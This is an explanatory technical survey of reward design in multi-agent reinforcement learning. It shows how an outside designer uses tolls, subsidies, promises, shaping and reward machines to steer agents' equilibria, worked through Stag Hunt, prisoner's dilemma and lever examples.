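# Designing rewards for multi-agent reinforcement learning: how an outside designer steers agents' equilibrium policies

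## What does the designer control, and what do the agents control?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action an agent receives a number, its reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards behaviour that has earned it more. If the agents' behaviour stabilises, it often does so at a pattern in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, but this pattern is not necessarily good for the group.

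Reward design, or incentive design, is the attempt to change agents' equilibrium policies from outside. The designer cannot choose the agents' actions, so it adds something to their rewards, such as a toll, a subsidy or a tax, and the agents then learn under the new rewards. Depending on the field, the designer is also called a leader, principal, planner or mediator.

*Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) gives everyday cases where such a designer might step in. Freelance taxi drivers cluster in the same popular districts and leave customers elsewhere without a cab, households overload the grid by drawing electricity at the same hours, and commuters jam the same roads. Software agents fail in much the same way. Standard training on individual rewards can lead them to overexploit a common resource until it degrades (*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience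 in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, 2026).

### Games, policies and equilibria

The usual model is a Markov game with n agents and a set of states. A state s describes everything about the present that matters for what comes next, such as the time of day and where each taxi is. At each step, all the agents choose their actions simultaneously. Agent i's action is aᵢ, and the list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. They also determine each agent's reward, Rᵢ(s, a), so one driver's earnings depend on where the other drivers went.

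With a single agent, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) attributes everything hard about the multi-agent case to replacing the single action and the single reward with lists that have one entry per agent.

A policy πᵢ gives the probability πᵢ(aᵢ | s) that agent i takes each action in each state. Write π for the policies of all the agents and π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except i. The value function measures how well agent i can expect to do from state s onwards:

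Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Here E is the average over the randomness in the policies and transitions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 at every step forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Vᵢ depends on every agent's policy in π, so agent i's value can fall because another agent changed its policy.

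A policy is a best response to π₋ᵢ if no other policy earns agent i more while the rest stay as they are. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every policy is a best response to the others:

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; ρᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy ρᵢ.

Garrido-Merchán describes an equilibrium in reinforcement-learning terms as n separate policy-improvement processes that have all stopped at once. Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that discounted games of this kind have at least one such equilibrium, though its policies may have to randomise. The definition does not mention the agents' total reward, and it allows more than one equilibrium.

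### The designer's problem

The reward Rᵢ stands for what the agent is after in its own right, such as a short journey to work. This is its intrinsic reward, and the designer cannot rewrite it. The designer can only add a term. In the formulation of Mguni and colleagues, agent i ends up with

Rᵢ(s, a) + Θ(s, a, w),

where Θ is the reward modification and w is a list of numbers that fixes its shape. For a road network, w might hold the coefficients of a curve that relates the toll on a road to the traffic on it. A negative Θ is a charge and a positive one a payment. It can depend on the actions of all the agents, or only on those of the agent who pays or collects.

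Each choice of w produces an induced game, G(w), with the same states, actions and transitions as before but different rewards. The designer sets w and the agents set π. Both sides' results depend on both choices, which is why the designer has to think ahead:

maximise J(w, π) over w, subject to π being a Nash equilibrium of G(w).

J is the designer's payoff. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with other optimisations inside its constraint. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the same structure, in which the designer modifies the rewards while anticipating how the agents will respond. For example, a toll that looks right for this morning's traffic may push cars onto a side street, and a designer who evaluates the toll against this morning's traffic will miss that effect. The designer has to evaluate the toll against the traffic that exists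 after drivers have adjusted to it.

Computationally, the problem is two nested loops. The inner loop trains the agents to convergence under the current w, and the outer loop scores the result and tries another w. Mguni and colleagues run both loops in simulation, before anyone pays a real toll, so they assume the designer knows the agents' intrinsic rewards or has a good enough proxy for them. They change only w and keep the game's other rules fixed, so the designer never forbids an action or moves a car.

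The statement is incomplete when G(w) has several equilibria. J(w, π) can then take different values for the same w, so the designer must assume something about which equilibrium the agents will reach.

Other papers set up the problem differently. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, look for a rule that does well on average over a family of one-shot games, where each induced game is a base game plus a perturbation. They replace Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, simplify the agents' side by assuming that agents do not affect one another. An example is passengers on a ride-sharing platform who each choose a travel plan to suit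 themselves. Each agent then solves its own Markov decision process, and the agents are linked only through the designer's payoff.

### What the designer wants and what it costs

Mguni and colleagues separate two kinds of objective. One concerns behaviour. Their traffic planner wants cars to spread evenly over a chosen set of roads, and the planner's reward at each moment is minus the distance between the actual flows and an even split:

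−√( Σₗ (f̄ − fₗ)² ),

where fₗ is the flow on road l and f̄ is the average flow over the set. The sum over time is zero if the roads always carry equal traffic and negative otherwise. In the same spirit, a taxi firm might compare where its drivers are with where it expects customers to be, and try to close the gap.

The other kind of objective concerns the agents' welfare, usually the sum of their values. For example, a road authority may want to minimise everybody's total travel time.

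The behaviour a designer targets may not be good for the agents. An even split of traffic makes sense for roads of similar capacity, but between a motorway and a lane it would slow most people down. A designer who targets behaviour must therefore already have worked out which behaviour is good. But the target is easy to check, because the designer can count cars without knowing what drivers care about.

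If welfare includes the designer's payments, a designer could raise measured welfare by handing out money without changing anyone's behaviour. Mguni and colleagues add up values that already include the reward modification, and the welfare example in Thoma and colleagues likewise uses the payoffs of the induced game. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by making the goal a function of the agents' policies alone (either their distance from a target policy or their total utility) and counting payments separately.

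Hence the cost term. The designer's payoff in Mguni and colleagues is

J(w, π) = E[ R_D(w, π) − λΨ(w, π) ],

where R_D is the designer's reward from the outcome, Ψ is the sum of all the modifications over agents and time, and λ is the weight on that sum. Take a welfare objective with λ = 1, and discount payments and rewards alike. The payments then cancel, which leaves the sum of the intrinsic rewards, and money becomes a pure transfer. A larger λ describes a designer who minds paying.

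Without some such term or limit, the problem is close to trivial. Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* that a mediator with unconstrained payments could enforce any outcome. A limit can also be a constraint such as weak budget balance, Ψ ≤ 0, which means that no net wealth passes from the designer to the agents. Tolls alone always satisfy this constraint, but subsidies satisfy it only if charges elsewhere cover them.

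Authors also disagree about which payments to count as the designer's cost. Wei and colleagues count all the payments the designer offers, whether or not an agent collects them. Ψ depends on π as well as on w, so it counts only the payments agents collect. The choice matters because an offered payment can change agents' behaviour even if no agent collects it.

### The Stag Hunt

A small game shows what the designer is up against. Two agents each choose to hunt or to gather. A hunt succeeds only if both take part, while gathering always brings in something. Huang and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row agent's first:

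| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Gather** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a Markov game with one state and one step. If both agents hunt, one who switches to gathering drops from 5 to 4, so joint hunting is a Nash equilibrium. If both gather, one who switches to hunting drops from 2 to 0, so joint gathering is also a Nash equilibrium. If one hunts and the other gathers, either would gain by switching, so neither of these outcomes is an equilibrium. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure (non-randomised) policies.

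Now suppose an agent thinks that the other will hunt with probability p. Hunting earns 5p on average. Gathering earns 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Hunting is the better choice only if

5p > 2 + 2p, which means p > 2/3.

An agent is indifferent between hunting and not hunting when the other hunts with probability exactly 2/3. If both hunt with that probability, they are in a third, randomised equilibrium, in which each agent's expected reward is 10/3.

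Because of the threshold, two agents who would both prefer 5 can end up with 2. Suppose they know nothing about each other and start by choosing at random. Against a partner who hunts half the time, hunting earns 2.5 on average and gathering earns 3, so both learn to gather, and as each gathers more, hunting becomes even less attractive to the other. Joint hunting is called payoff-dominant because both agents earn more there than at the other equilibrium. Joint gathering is called risk-dominant because gathering is the safer choice when an agent is uncertain about its partner. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, agents that follow a standard learning rule may fail to reach the hunting equilibrium, depending on where they start.

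The same paper applies the game to technology adoption. Hunting represents buying a sustainable but expensive product whose price falls once enough people buy it, and gathering represents buying the cheap, inferior one. A population can stay with the inferior product for years even though everyone would be better off if they all switched together.

The designer's two kinds of objective agree in this game, because joint hunting is both the obvious target behaviour and the outcome with the highest total payoff (10, against 4 in every other cell). Joint hunting is already an equilibrium, so the difficulty is getting the agents to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium unless someone changes the rewards. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0, so each agent does better by defecting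 whatever the other does.

### Mechanism design and team training

Classical mechanism design is an older theory from economics of how to shape a game so that self-interested people produce a good result. It starts from a different obstacle, which is that the designer does not know what the participants want. Each participant has a private type, such as how much a painting is worth to them, and sends the designer a report of it, which may be false. The designer chooses rules that turn the reports into an outcome and payments, and tries to ensure that no participant gains by lying.

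In a second-price auction, the textbook case, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 wins with an honest bid of 10 and gains 3. A bid of 12 would gain the same 3, and a bid of 5 would lose the item. A bidder who values the item at 5 could win by bidding 8, but would pay 7 and be 2 worse off.

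In the basic reward-design problem, the designer observes states and actions and attaches payments to them, but the other rules of the game are already fixed and the agents submit no reports. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives the examples of a network manager, who cannot simply change the communication protocols of a distributed system, and a broker, who cannot rewrite the rules of somebody else's auction. Both can only promise payments, so they must be able to observe what the agents did, and the agents must believe the promises.

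Mguni and colleagues add that mechanism design usually restricts agents to quasi-linear rewards, in which money is an additive term, whereas their own framework allows more general rewards. But they assume that the designer knows the agents' intrinsic rewards, while mechanism design was built to handle agents' private knowledge of their rewards. Mechanism design and reward design also overlap. Garrido-Merchán treats reward design for a single learner as mechanism design with one participant, and Song (2026), in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, argues for combining top-down rules with cooperation that agents learn themselves.

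In team training, the designer sets the agents' policies directly. If one organisation owns all the agents and they can all see the state, it can treat their joint action as a single action and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. In the Stag Hunt, it would set both policies to "hunt" and collect 10.

A common reward is not enough to reproduce this. Garrido-Merchán gives a game with three actions in which both agents always receive the same reward. They each get 10, 6 or 4 if they match on the first, second or third action, lose 20 if one picks the first and the other the second, and get 0 otherwise. A central controller picks the first action for both, and they get 10. Agents that learn separately each face a partner that is still exploring. Against a partner that picks at random, the three actions yield on average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so both agents learn to pick the third action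 and get only 4. They miss the best outcome despite sharing a reward because each chooses its own policy.

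## Which outcomes can a reward change produce, and at what cost?

An equilibrium depends on how each agent's options compare with one another. Adding the same amount to all of an agent's options leaves that comparison unchanged, so a designer can spend a great deal this way without affecting the equilibrium. With the right promises, a designer can also change behaviour completely at no cost, because the promised payments never come due.

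### Changes that leave the equilibria alone

Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A football-playing agent that earns a reward only for goals takes a long time to work out which of its earlier moves helped, so an engineer might also reward it for progress up the pitch. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards and neglects the goals. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced for single agents in 1999, removes this risk. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. For a move from s to s′ the payment is

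F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's own discount factor.

Suppose γ = 0.9, and a taxi firm sets the potential of the railway station at 10 and that of everywhere else at 0. A driver who starts elsewhere gains 9 for driving to the station, loses 1 for each further step there (0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1), and loses 10 for leaving. If the driver leaves at the step after arriving, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If the driver stays forever, the losses of 1 at every step from the second onwards also have a discounted total of 9, so they cancel the gain too.

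The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In this telescoping sum, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if the run goes on forever, and if the run ends, the engineer sets the final state's potential to zero. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀) in both cases, which the agent cannot influence.

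Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the result to Markov games. Each agent i may have its own potential Φᵢ, and its value under any set of policies π becomes Vᵢ(s; π) − Φᵢ(s). Both sides of the Nash inequality change by the same amount, so the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original. Devlin and Kudenko had already published a proof of this in 2011, but Lu and colleagues also proved a converse: if a payment depends only on the old and new states and is not derived from a potential in this way, it changes the equilibria of some game. It may still leave the equilibria of the designer's particular game unchanged.

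A payment that depends on actions can change the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán replaces each agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both rewards. With the payoffs given earlier, each agent gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The added term works because an agent's own action affects the other's reward. In a one-shot game, a bonus that depended only on the other agent's action would leave the equilibria unchanged.

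Potential-based shaping cannot create an equilibrium, but it can affect which of the existing ones the agents learn. The shaping rewards cancel only over a whole run, while a learner updates its estimates at each step and may receive the bonus for reaching a state long before the deduction for leaving it. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state, shaping has the same effect as starting from different estimates. In a game with several equilibria, those starting estimates can determine which one the agents reach.

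The designer has little control over this effect. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the invariance theorem does not determine the direction or size of any change in learning. According to *SAT-MARL* (2020), shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the potential. Mguni and colleagues did not use the method because it does not guarantee better equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, which has one state and one step, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the reward for both actions, so it gives the agents no incentive to choose one over the other.

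The guarantee also depends on computing the shaping rewards consistently. The potential may change during training, provided the agent loses the same value on leaving a state that it gained on entering. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that software breaks the telescoping if it stores old transitions and later recomputes only the arrival term of each shaping reward. Using different discount factors for shaping and learning also breaks it. If the taxi firm calculated its payments with γ = 1, a driver would earn 10 for reaching the station and pay 10 for leaving it one step later. At the driver's discount factor of 0.9, that charge is worth only 9, so driving in and out would be profitable. *SAT-MARL* used 1.0 for shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning, and reports that the mismatch made a negligible difference in its experiments.

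### Promises that never fall due

The designer has to attach payments to actions to create or remove equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, the simplest such payment is a bonus b for each agent that hunts. Hunting then earns 5 + b against 4 for gathering if the other agent hunts, and b against 2 if the other agent gathers. Once b exceeds 2, hunting is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so joint gathering is no longer an equilibrium. But both agents then hunt and collect the bonus, so the designer pays more than 4 in every round.

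With a smaller bonus of b = 1, joint gathering remains an equilibrium, but an agent now prefers to hunt if it believes the other will hunt with probability above 1/3, down from 2/3 without the bonus.

Most of the money in the first scheme is wasted. An agent whose partner hunts already prefers to hunt, so the bonus matters only when the partner gathers. The designer can therefore promise the bonus to a lone hunter and to nobody else. With a promise of 3, the game becomes

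| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| **Gather** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |

Hunting earns an agent 5 rather than 4 if the other agent hunts, and 3 rather than 2 if it doesn't, so hunting is again the better choice in both cases. Any promise above 2 would have the same effect. The designer pays nothing, because both agents hunt and neither is a lone hunter.

Monderer and Tennenholtz turned this idea into a general theory called k-implementation. The designer can promise non-negative payments that depend on what all the agents do, but cannot charge anyone. They assume only that no agent uses a dominated action, meaning one that another action always matches and sometimes beats. A k-implementation of an outcome is a set of promises that makes that outcome the agents' only undominated choice and costs the designer at most k.

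The cheapest promises are easy to find. Let z be the target outcome, zᵢ agent i's part in it and z₋ᵢ everybody else's. Paying agent i for any action other than zᵢ would only make zᵢ less attractive, so the designer pays for zᵢ alone. For each combination of the others' actions, the designer tops up the reward from zᵢ until it matches agent i's best alternative, and adds a little extra in some case other than the target so that zᵢ strictly wins there. If everybody plays their part, only the top-up at z itself falls due. The price of z is therefore

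k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [ Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ],

where Uᵢ is agent i's original reward and x ranges over its actions. This is the total of what the agents could each gain by deviating alone. It equals zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium in pure policies, so any such equilibrium is free to install.

The designer can also steer agents to a bad equilibrium at no cost. In the Stag Hunt, promising more than 1 to a lone gatherer would make gathering dominant. To get one agent to hunt while the other gathers, the designer would have to pay 3, because the hunter could gain 2 by switching and the gatherer could gain 1.

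To get mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the designer must pay 4 a round, because each agent gives up a gain of 2 by not defecting. Cooperation raises the agents' total intrinsic reward from 2 to 6, so a designer who values a unit of their reward as much as a unit of payment only breaks even. The designer has to pay because it isn't allowed to charge the agents. If it could fine defectors slightly more than 2, cooperation would be dominant, and no one would pay the fine because both agents would cooperate.

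A free promise still works only if the designer can observe the agents' actions and the agents trust the designer. If they doubt that a lone hunter will be paid, they are back in the original game. The promise also costs nothing only once the agents have settled, because while they are still exploring, one will sometimes hunt alone and collect the payment. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* applies related promises to agents that are still learning, and the average payment shrinks towards zero.

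A designer can also promise large payments and never have to make them. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast service provider, worth 6 to an agent who has it to itself, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a provider halves its value to each. The designer wants the agents to use different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Choosing fast becomes dominant for agent 1 and choosing slow for agent 2, so they use different providers and the designer pays nothing.

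But if both agents use the fast provider, agent 1 gets 13 and agent 2 gets 3. Their total is 16, compared with 10 in the intended outcome, so if they could make a side deal, they would share the fast provider and split the designer's money. Promises of 1 and 4 are enough to make the target actions dominant, and with those promises the agents would gain nothing from a side deal.

Two other cases are harder. In the first, the designer will accept any of several outcomes and wants the cheapest way to guarantee one of them. Deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as games grow. In the second, the target outcome requires agents to randomise, and a designer who sees only actions cannot tell whether an agent really did so. The designer then needs either access to the agents' code, as the administrator of a system that runs its users'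 programs might have, or an additional device that coordinates the agents' random choices.

### Installing a randomised equilibrium

When the target is randomised, making actions dominant also fails for a more basic reason. An agent mixes two actions only if it finds them equally good, so neither can be strictly better than the other. The designer can instead aim for a game in which the target is the only equilibrium. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The designer can raise or lower any reward within the limits −b and b, as long as the game stays zero-sum. A designer might do this to make an unfair game fair, or to spread players across all the available roads or advertising slots.

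Take a one-shot game first. R is the table of player 1's payoffs, with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's, and player 2 receives the negative of each entry. The target policies are p for player 1 and q for player 2. The support of a policy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. The value v is player 1's average payoff at the target. Wu and colleagues proved that (p, q) is the only equilibrium if and only if the game meets three conditions:

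- Every action in a player's support earns that player the same against the other's target policy, so player 1 averages v from each row it uses and player 2 averages −v from each column it uses.
- Every action outside a player's support earns that player strictly less.
- The following matrix is invertible, where R_IJ is the part of R that covers the two supports and **1** is a column of ones:

[ R_IJ −**1** ]
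[ **1**ᵀ 0 ]

The first two conditions make (p, q) an equilibrium, but they do not rule out others. In a two-by-two game whose payoffs are all zero, both conditions hold when each player picks its actions with equal probability, but they also hold for any other pair of policies that uses both actions. The third condition excludes such cases. Player 2's probabilities and the value v must solve linear equations stating that every row in the support averages v and that the probabilities add up to 1. If the matrix is invertible, the equations have only one solution. If it is not, either player 1 or player 2 can shift a little probability between its actions without affecting the opponent's payoffs, which gives a second equilibrium.

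An invertible matrix must be square, so the two supports must contain the same number of actions. For example, a designer can make both players mix three actions, but cannot make player 1 mix two while player 2 always plays one, because player 1 would then be indifferent between its two actions and a slightly different mixture would also be an equilibrium. The designer faces almost no other restrictions, but the target value must lie strictly between −b and b, because otherwise the rewards could not make the alternatives worse.

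For any target with equal supports, Wu and colleagues construct a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors that has value 0 and that target as its only equilibrium, which proves that equal supports are sufficient. For Markov games, they apply the conditions in every state at every time step. Each payoff table then contains the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and the overall value over H steps must lie between −Hb and Hb.

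Finding the lowest-cost modification is harder than finding one that works, because invertibility is awkward to impose in an optimisation. The Relax And Perturb algorithm handles this in two stages. The first drops the invertibility condition and finds the lowest-cost rewards that satisfy the other conditions, requiring each strict inequality to hold by a small margin ι. If the cost function is convex, this is a convex problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly.

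The algorithm then adds a tiny random multiple, of size at most λ, of the generalised rock-paper-scissors game. That game has the same target equilibrium and value 0, so adding it keeps the players indifferent within their supports and doesn't change the value. It also makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. As ι and λ shrink, the cost approaches its minimum. The algorithm took roughly 10 seconds on a laptop to modify a game with 512 actions per player.

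One example is a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors that adds fire and water. At equilibrium, players should use fire and water a third of the time each and the other three actions a ninth of the time each, which is hard for people to work out. The algorithm makes all five actions equally likely by changing only the payoffs between fire and water, from 1 to 3 for the winner and from −1 to −3 for the loser. Another example is a simplified version of the finger-guessing game Morra, in which player 1 loses an average of 1/12 per round. The algorithm makes the game fair without changing how anyone should play, by altering one payoff by about 0.04 and two others by about 0.14.

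The cost of a reward change depends on how the designer pays for it. Wu and colleagues distinguish a one-time cost, the sum of all the changes to the payoff table, from a "forever" cost, which weights each change by how often the players reach that entry at equilibrium. For a pure target, the forever cost can be zero, because the designer can leave the payoff at the target unchanged and make every solo deviation from it unattractive. This resembles the promise to a lone hunter, but it can also work for targets that were not equilibria before, because this designer can lower rewards as well as raise them. With a randomised target, the players keep reaching every combination of actions in the supports, so the designer keeps paying for any change to those entries.

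The results cover only zero-sum games and assume the players know the modified payoffs exactly. The same mathematics describes malicious reward tampering, in which an attacker alters rewards so that agents settle on policies the attacker chose.

### When rewards must come from a short list

Many real rewards cannot take arbitrary values. An employee's evaluation may be a grade from A to F, and a match may end only in a win, a draw or a loss. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked what a designer can do if every reward must come from a finite set Ω and the target is a single action for each agent.

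In a zero-sum game, Ω needs at least three values. Suppose player 1 gets r at the target. Player 1 must get less than r if it deviates and more than r if player 2 deviates, because player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. Ω must therefore contain r, a value below r and a value above r. Three values are also enough for any target.

In a zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium of this kind is the only equilibrium, but a general-sum game can have more than one strict equilibrium, as the Stag Hunt does. For general-sum games, Han and colleagues therefore make the target actions strictly dominant, which requires only two reward values. Each agent gets the higher value for its target action and the lower value for any other action, regardless of what the others do. A game can have a unique equilibrium without dominant actions, so the minimum cost of making the target actions dominant may be higher than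 the minimum cost of making the equilibrium unique.

Their two-by-two example shows how the restriction works. The table gives player 1's payoffs in a zero-sum game, and Ω = {−1, 0, 1, 2}:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is Top and Left. Player 2 already has a reason to stay at Left, since moving to Right would give player 1 a payoff of 2. But when player 2 plays Left, player 1 gets 0 from either row and has no reason to prefer Top. The designer can raise the Top-Left payoff from 0 to 1, which gives 0 < 1 < 2, or lower the Bottom-Left payoff from 0 to −1, which gives −1 < 0 < 2. Either change makes the target the unique equilibrium, at a one-time cost of 1. No lower cost is possible, because the target is not the unique equilibrium of the original game and the allowed values are 1 apart.

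The two solutions differ in cost when it is measured over an unlimited number of rounds. Raising the Top-Left payoff transfers 1 to player 1 in every round, while lowering the Bottom-Left payoff affects only an outcome that the players no longer reach.

If payoffs could be any real number, the designer could always break the tie with a smaller change, so no solution would have the lowest cost. That is why Relax And Perturb needs margins and only approaches the optimum. A finite set of allowed values has a smallest gap between them, so an exact optimum exists. Han and colleagues' algorithm tries each allowed value as the target's payoff. For each one, it rounds every other payoff to the nearest allowed value. If rounding would violate an inequality, it instead uses the next allowed value below or above the target's, as the inequality requires. It then keeps the result with the lowest cost.

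In general-sum games, the algorithm does this separately for each agent and each combination of the others' actions. In the Stag Hunt, with whole-number rewards from 0 to 5, making hunting dominant requires a total change of 3 per agent. The lone-hunter promise in the table above is one of the optimal solutions. The running time grows exponentially with the number of agents, as does the size of the payoff table.

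### Payments that depend on history

So far each payment has depended only on the current state and actions. A designer can do more if payments also depend on the past. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) studies reward machines, small automata that track what has happened and pay agents according to both that record and the current state. Agents care about their average reward per step over an endless run, and the designer's payoff is its own average reward minus what it pays. The designer can pay out at most a fixed budget at each step and cannot charge agents.

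In their example, a single robot should repeatedly carry goods from a place t to a place m. It can go through corridor l or corridor r, and it can turn back to t from either one. After reaching m, it returns to t. The designer earns 2 whenever the robot is at m and 1 whenever it is at l, and would rather it avoided r, which is under maintenance. The robot has no preferences of its own, so in the worst case it shuttles between t and r forever and the designer gets 0.

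Suppose the budget is 1 per step and payments are whole numbers. If the designer pays the robot 1 at m, the robot has no reason to prefer l to r. If it goes through r, the designer earns 2 and pays 1 every three steps, a net average of 1/3 per step. If the designer pays 1 at l instead, the robot does best by going back and forth between t and l, and the designer nets 0. Paying 1 at both l and m also yields an average of 1/3. But a reward machine can make the payment of 1 at m conditional on the robot having come through l. The robot then repeats t, l, m, and the designer averages (1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

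The designer can do better by paying less often. If the machine counts deliveries and pays 1 for every second trip through l, the designer earns 6 and pays 1 every six steps, which averages 5/6. Paying after every n trips gives an average of 1 − 1/(3n), which approaches 1 as n grows. But if the designer stops paying altogether, the robot is indifferent again and the worst case falls back to 0. There is therefore no best reward machine, since one with more memory can always do better, and Najib and Perelli look for machines that come within a chosen distance ε of the best achievable payoff. The example also assumes that the robot cares only about long-run averages. A robot that discounted the future would still make the trips here, since it has nothing else to gain, but if travelling reduced its reward even slightly, it would not keep travelling for a payment that was too far off.

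A reward machine turns the game into a larger one whose state includes the machine's memory. Najib and Perelli also treat the designer as an extra player whose actions are payments, so that a reward machine is a strategy for that player. They ask whether some machine can raise the designer's payoff by more than a given amount, first in the equilibrium that is best for the designer (weak improvement) and then in the one that is worst (strong improvement). To answer this, they use a binary search that repeatedly checks whether an equilibrium exists in which the designer's payoff falls in a given range.

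Each check is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. The search needs only a modest number of checks, which puts the weak version in the class Δ₂ᴾ. Najib and Perelli state the same bound for the strong version, but the procedure they describe for it has a gap. It takes the lowest payoff over all machines and equilibria together, whereas the designer wants the machine whose lowest equilibrium payoff is highest. In the robot example, that joint minimum cannot exceed 0 because one of the available machines never gives any reward, even though another guarantees a payoff of 2/3.

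Their lower bounds do not rely on this procedure. Strong improvement is NP-hard, and weak improvement is coNP-hard, the equivalent of NP-hardness for showing that something does not exist. The proofs use games in which a good equilibrium corresponds to a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, and finding such a route is a classic hard problem. So even a designer who knows the game completely has no known efficient method that can always determine whether history-dependent payments would help.

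## When does the designer's problem have a solution?

The robot in the reward-machine example had no best payment scheme, because a machine with more memory could always save the designer a little more. There may be no best scheme even when one agent makes one decision and the designer chooses a single number.

A design problem is well-posed if every reward modification w gives the designer exactly one payoff, some allowed w achieves the highest payoff, and the payoff changes continuously with w. The bilevel problem can fail all three conditions because agents may be indifferent between policies or have several equilibria.

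### An agent and a lever

Suppose a designer gains 10 if an agent pulls a lever, and pays the agent w for a pull. The effort of pulling lowers the agent's payoff by 1, so it gets w − 1 if it pulls and 0 if it doesn't. When w is below 1, the agent doesn't pull and the designer gets 0. When w is above 1, the agent pulls and the designer gets 10 − w. At w = 1 the agent is indifferent, so the designer could get 0, 9 or, if the agent randomises, any expected payoff in between.

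Under the optimistic response, the agent pulls at w = 1, so the best payment is 1 and the designer gets 9. Under the pessimistic response, the agent doesn't pull at w = 1. The designer can get 8.9 by paying 1.1 and 8.99 by paying 1.01, but she can't get 9. She could always do better by paying slightly less, as long as the payment stays above 1, so no payment is best. If payments came in whole cents, 1.01 would be the best, for the same reason that the finite reward sets of Han and colleagues have exact optima.

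Under the optimistic assumption, the designer has a best payment, w = 1, but the designer's payoff jumps from 0 to 9 exactly there. If the agent's effort costs 1.01 instead of 1, a designer who pays 1 gets nothing.

Now suppose the agent responds gradually and pulls with probability

p(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w − 1)/τ)).

The number τ is called the temperature. With τ = 0.1, the agent pulls half the time at w = 1, 73% of the time at w = 1.1 and 99% of the time at w = 1.5. The designer's payoff is p(w)(10 − w). Raising w makes a pull more likely but also more expensive, and the two effects balance where

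(1 − p(w))(10 − w) = τ.

For τ = 0.1 the solution is w ≈ 1.44, which gives the designer about 8.46. Compared with the 9 of the original problem, the designer loses 0.44 through the higher payment and 0.10 through missed pulls. In return, the problem is well-posed. Other temperatures give different trade-offs:

| Temperature τ | Best payment | Chance of a pull | Designer's payoff | Slope of the payoff at w = 1 |
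|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 86% | 6.18 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 98.8% | 8.46 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 99.9% | 8.92 | 224.5 |

As the temperature falls, the payoff approaches 9, but the curve becomes so steep near w = 1 that it is hardly better than a jump.

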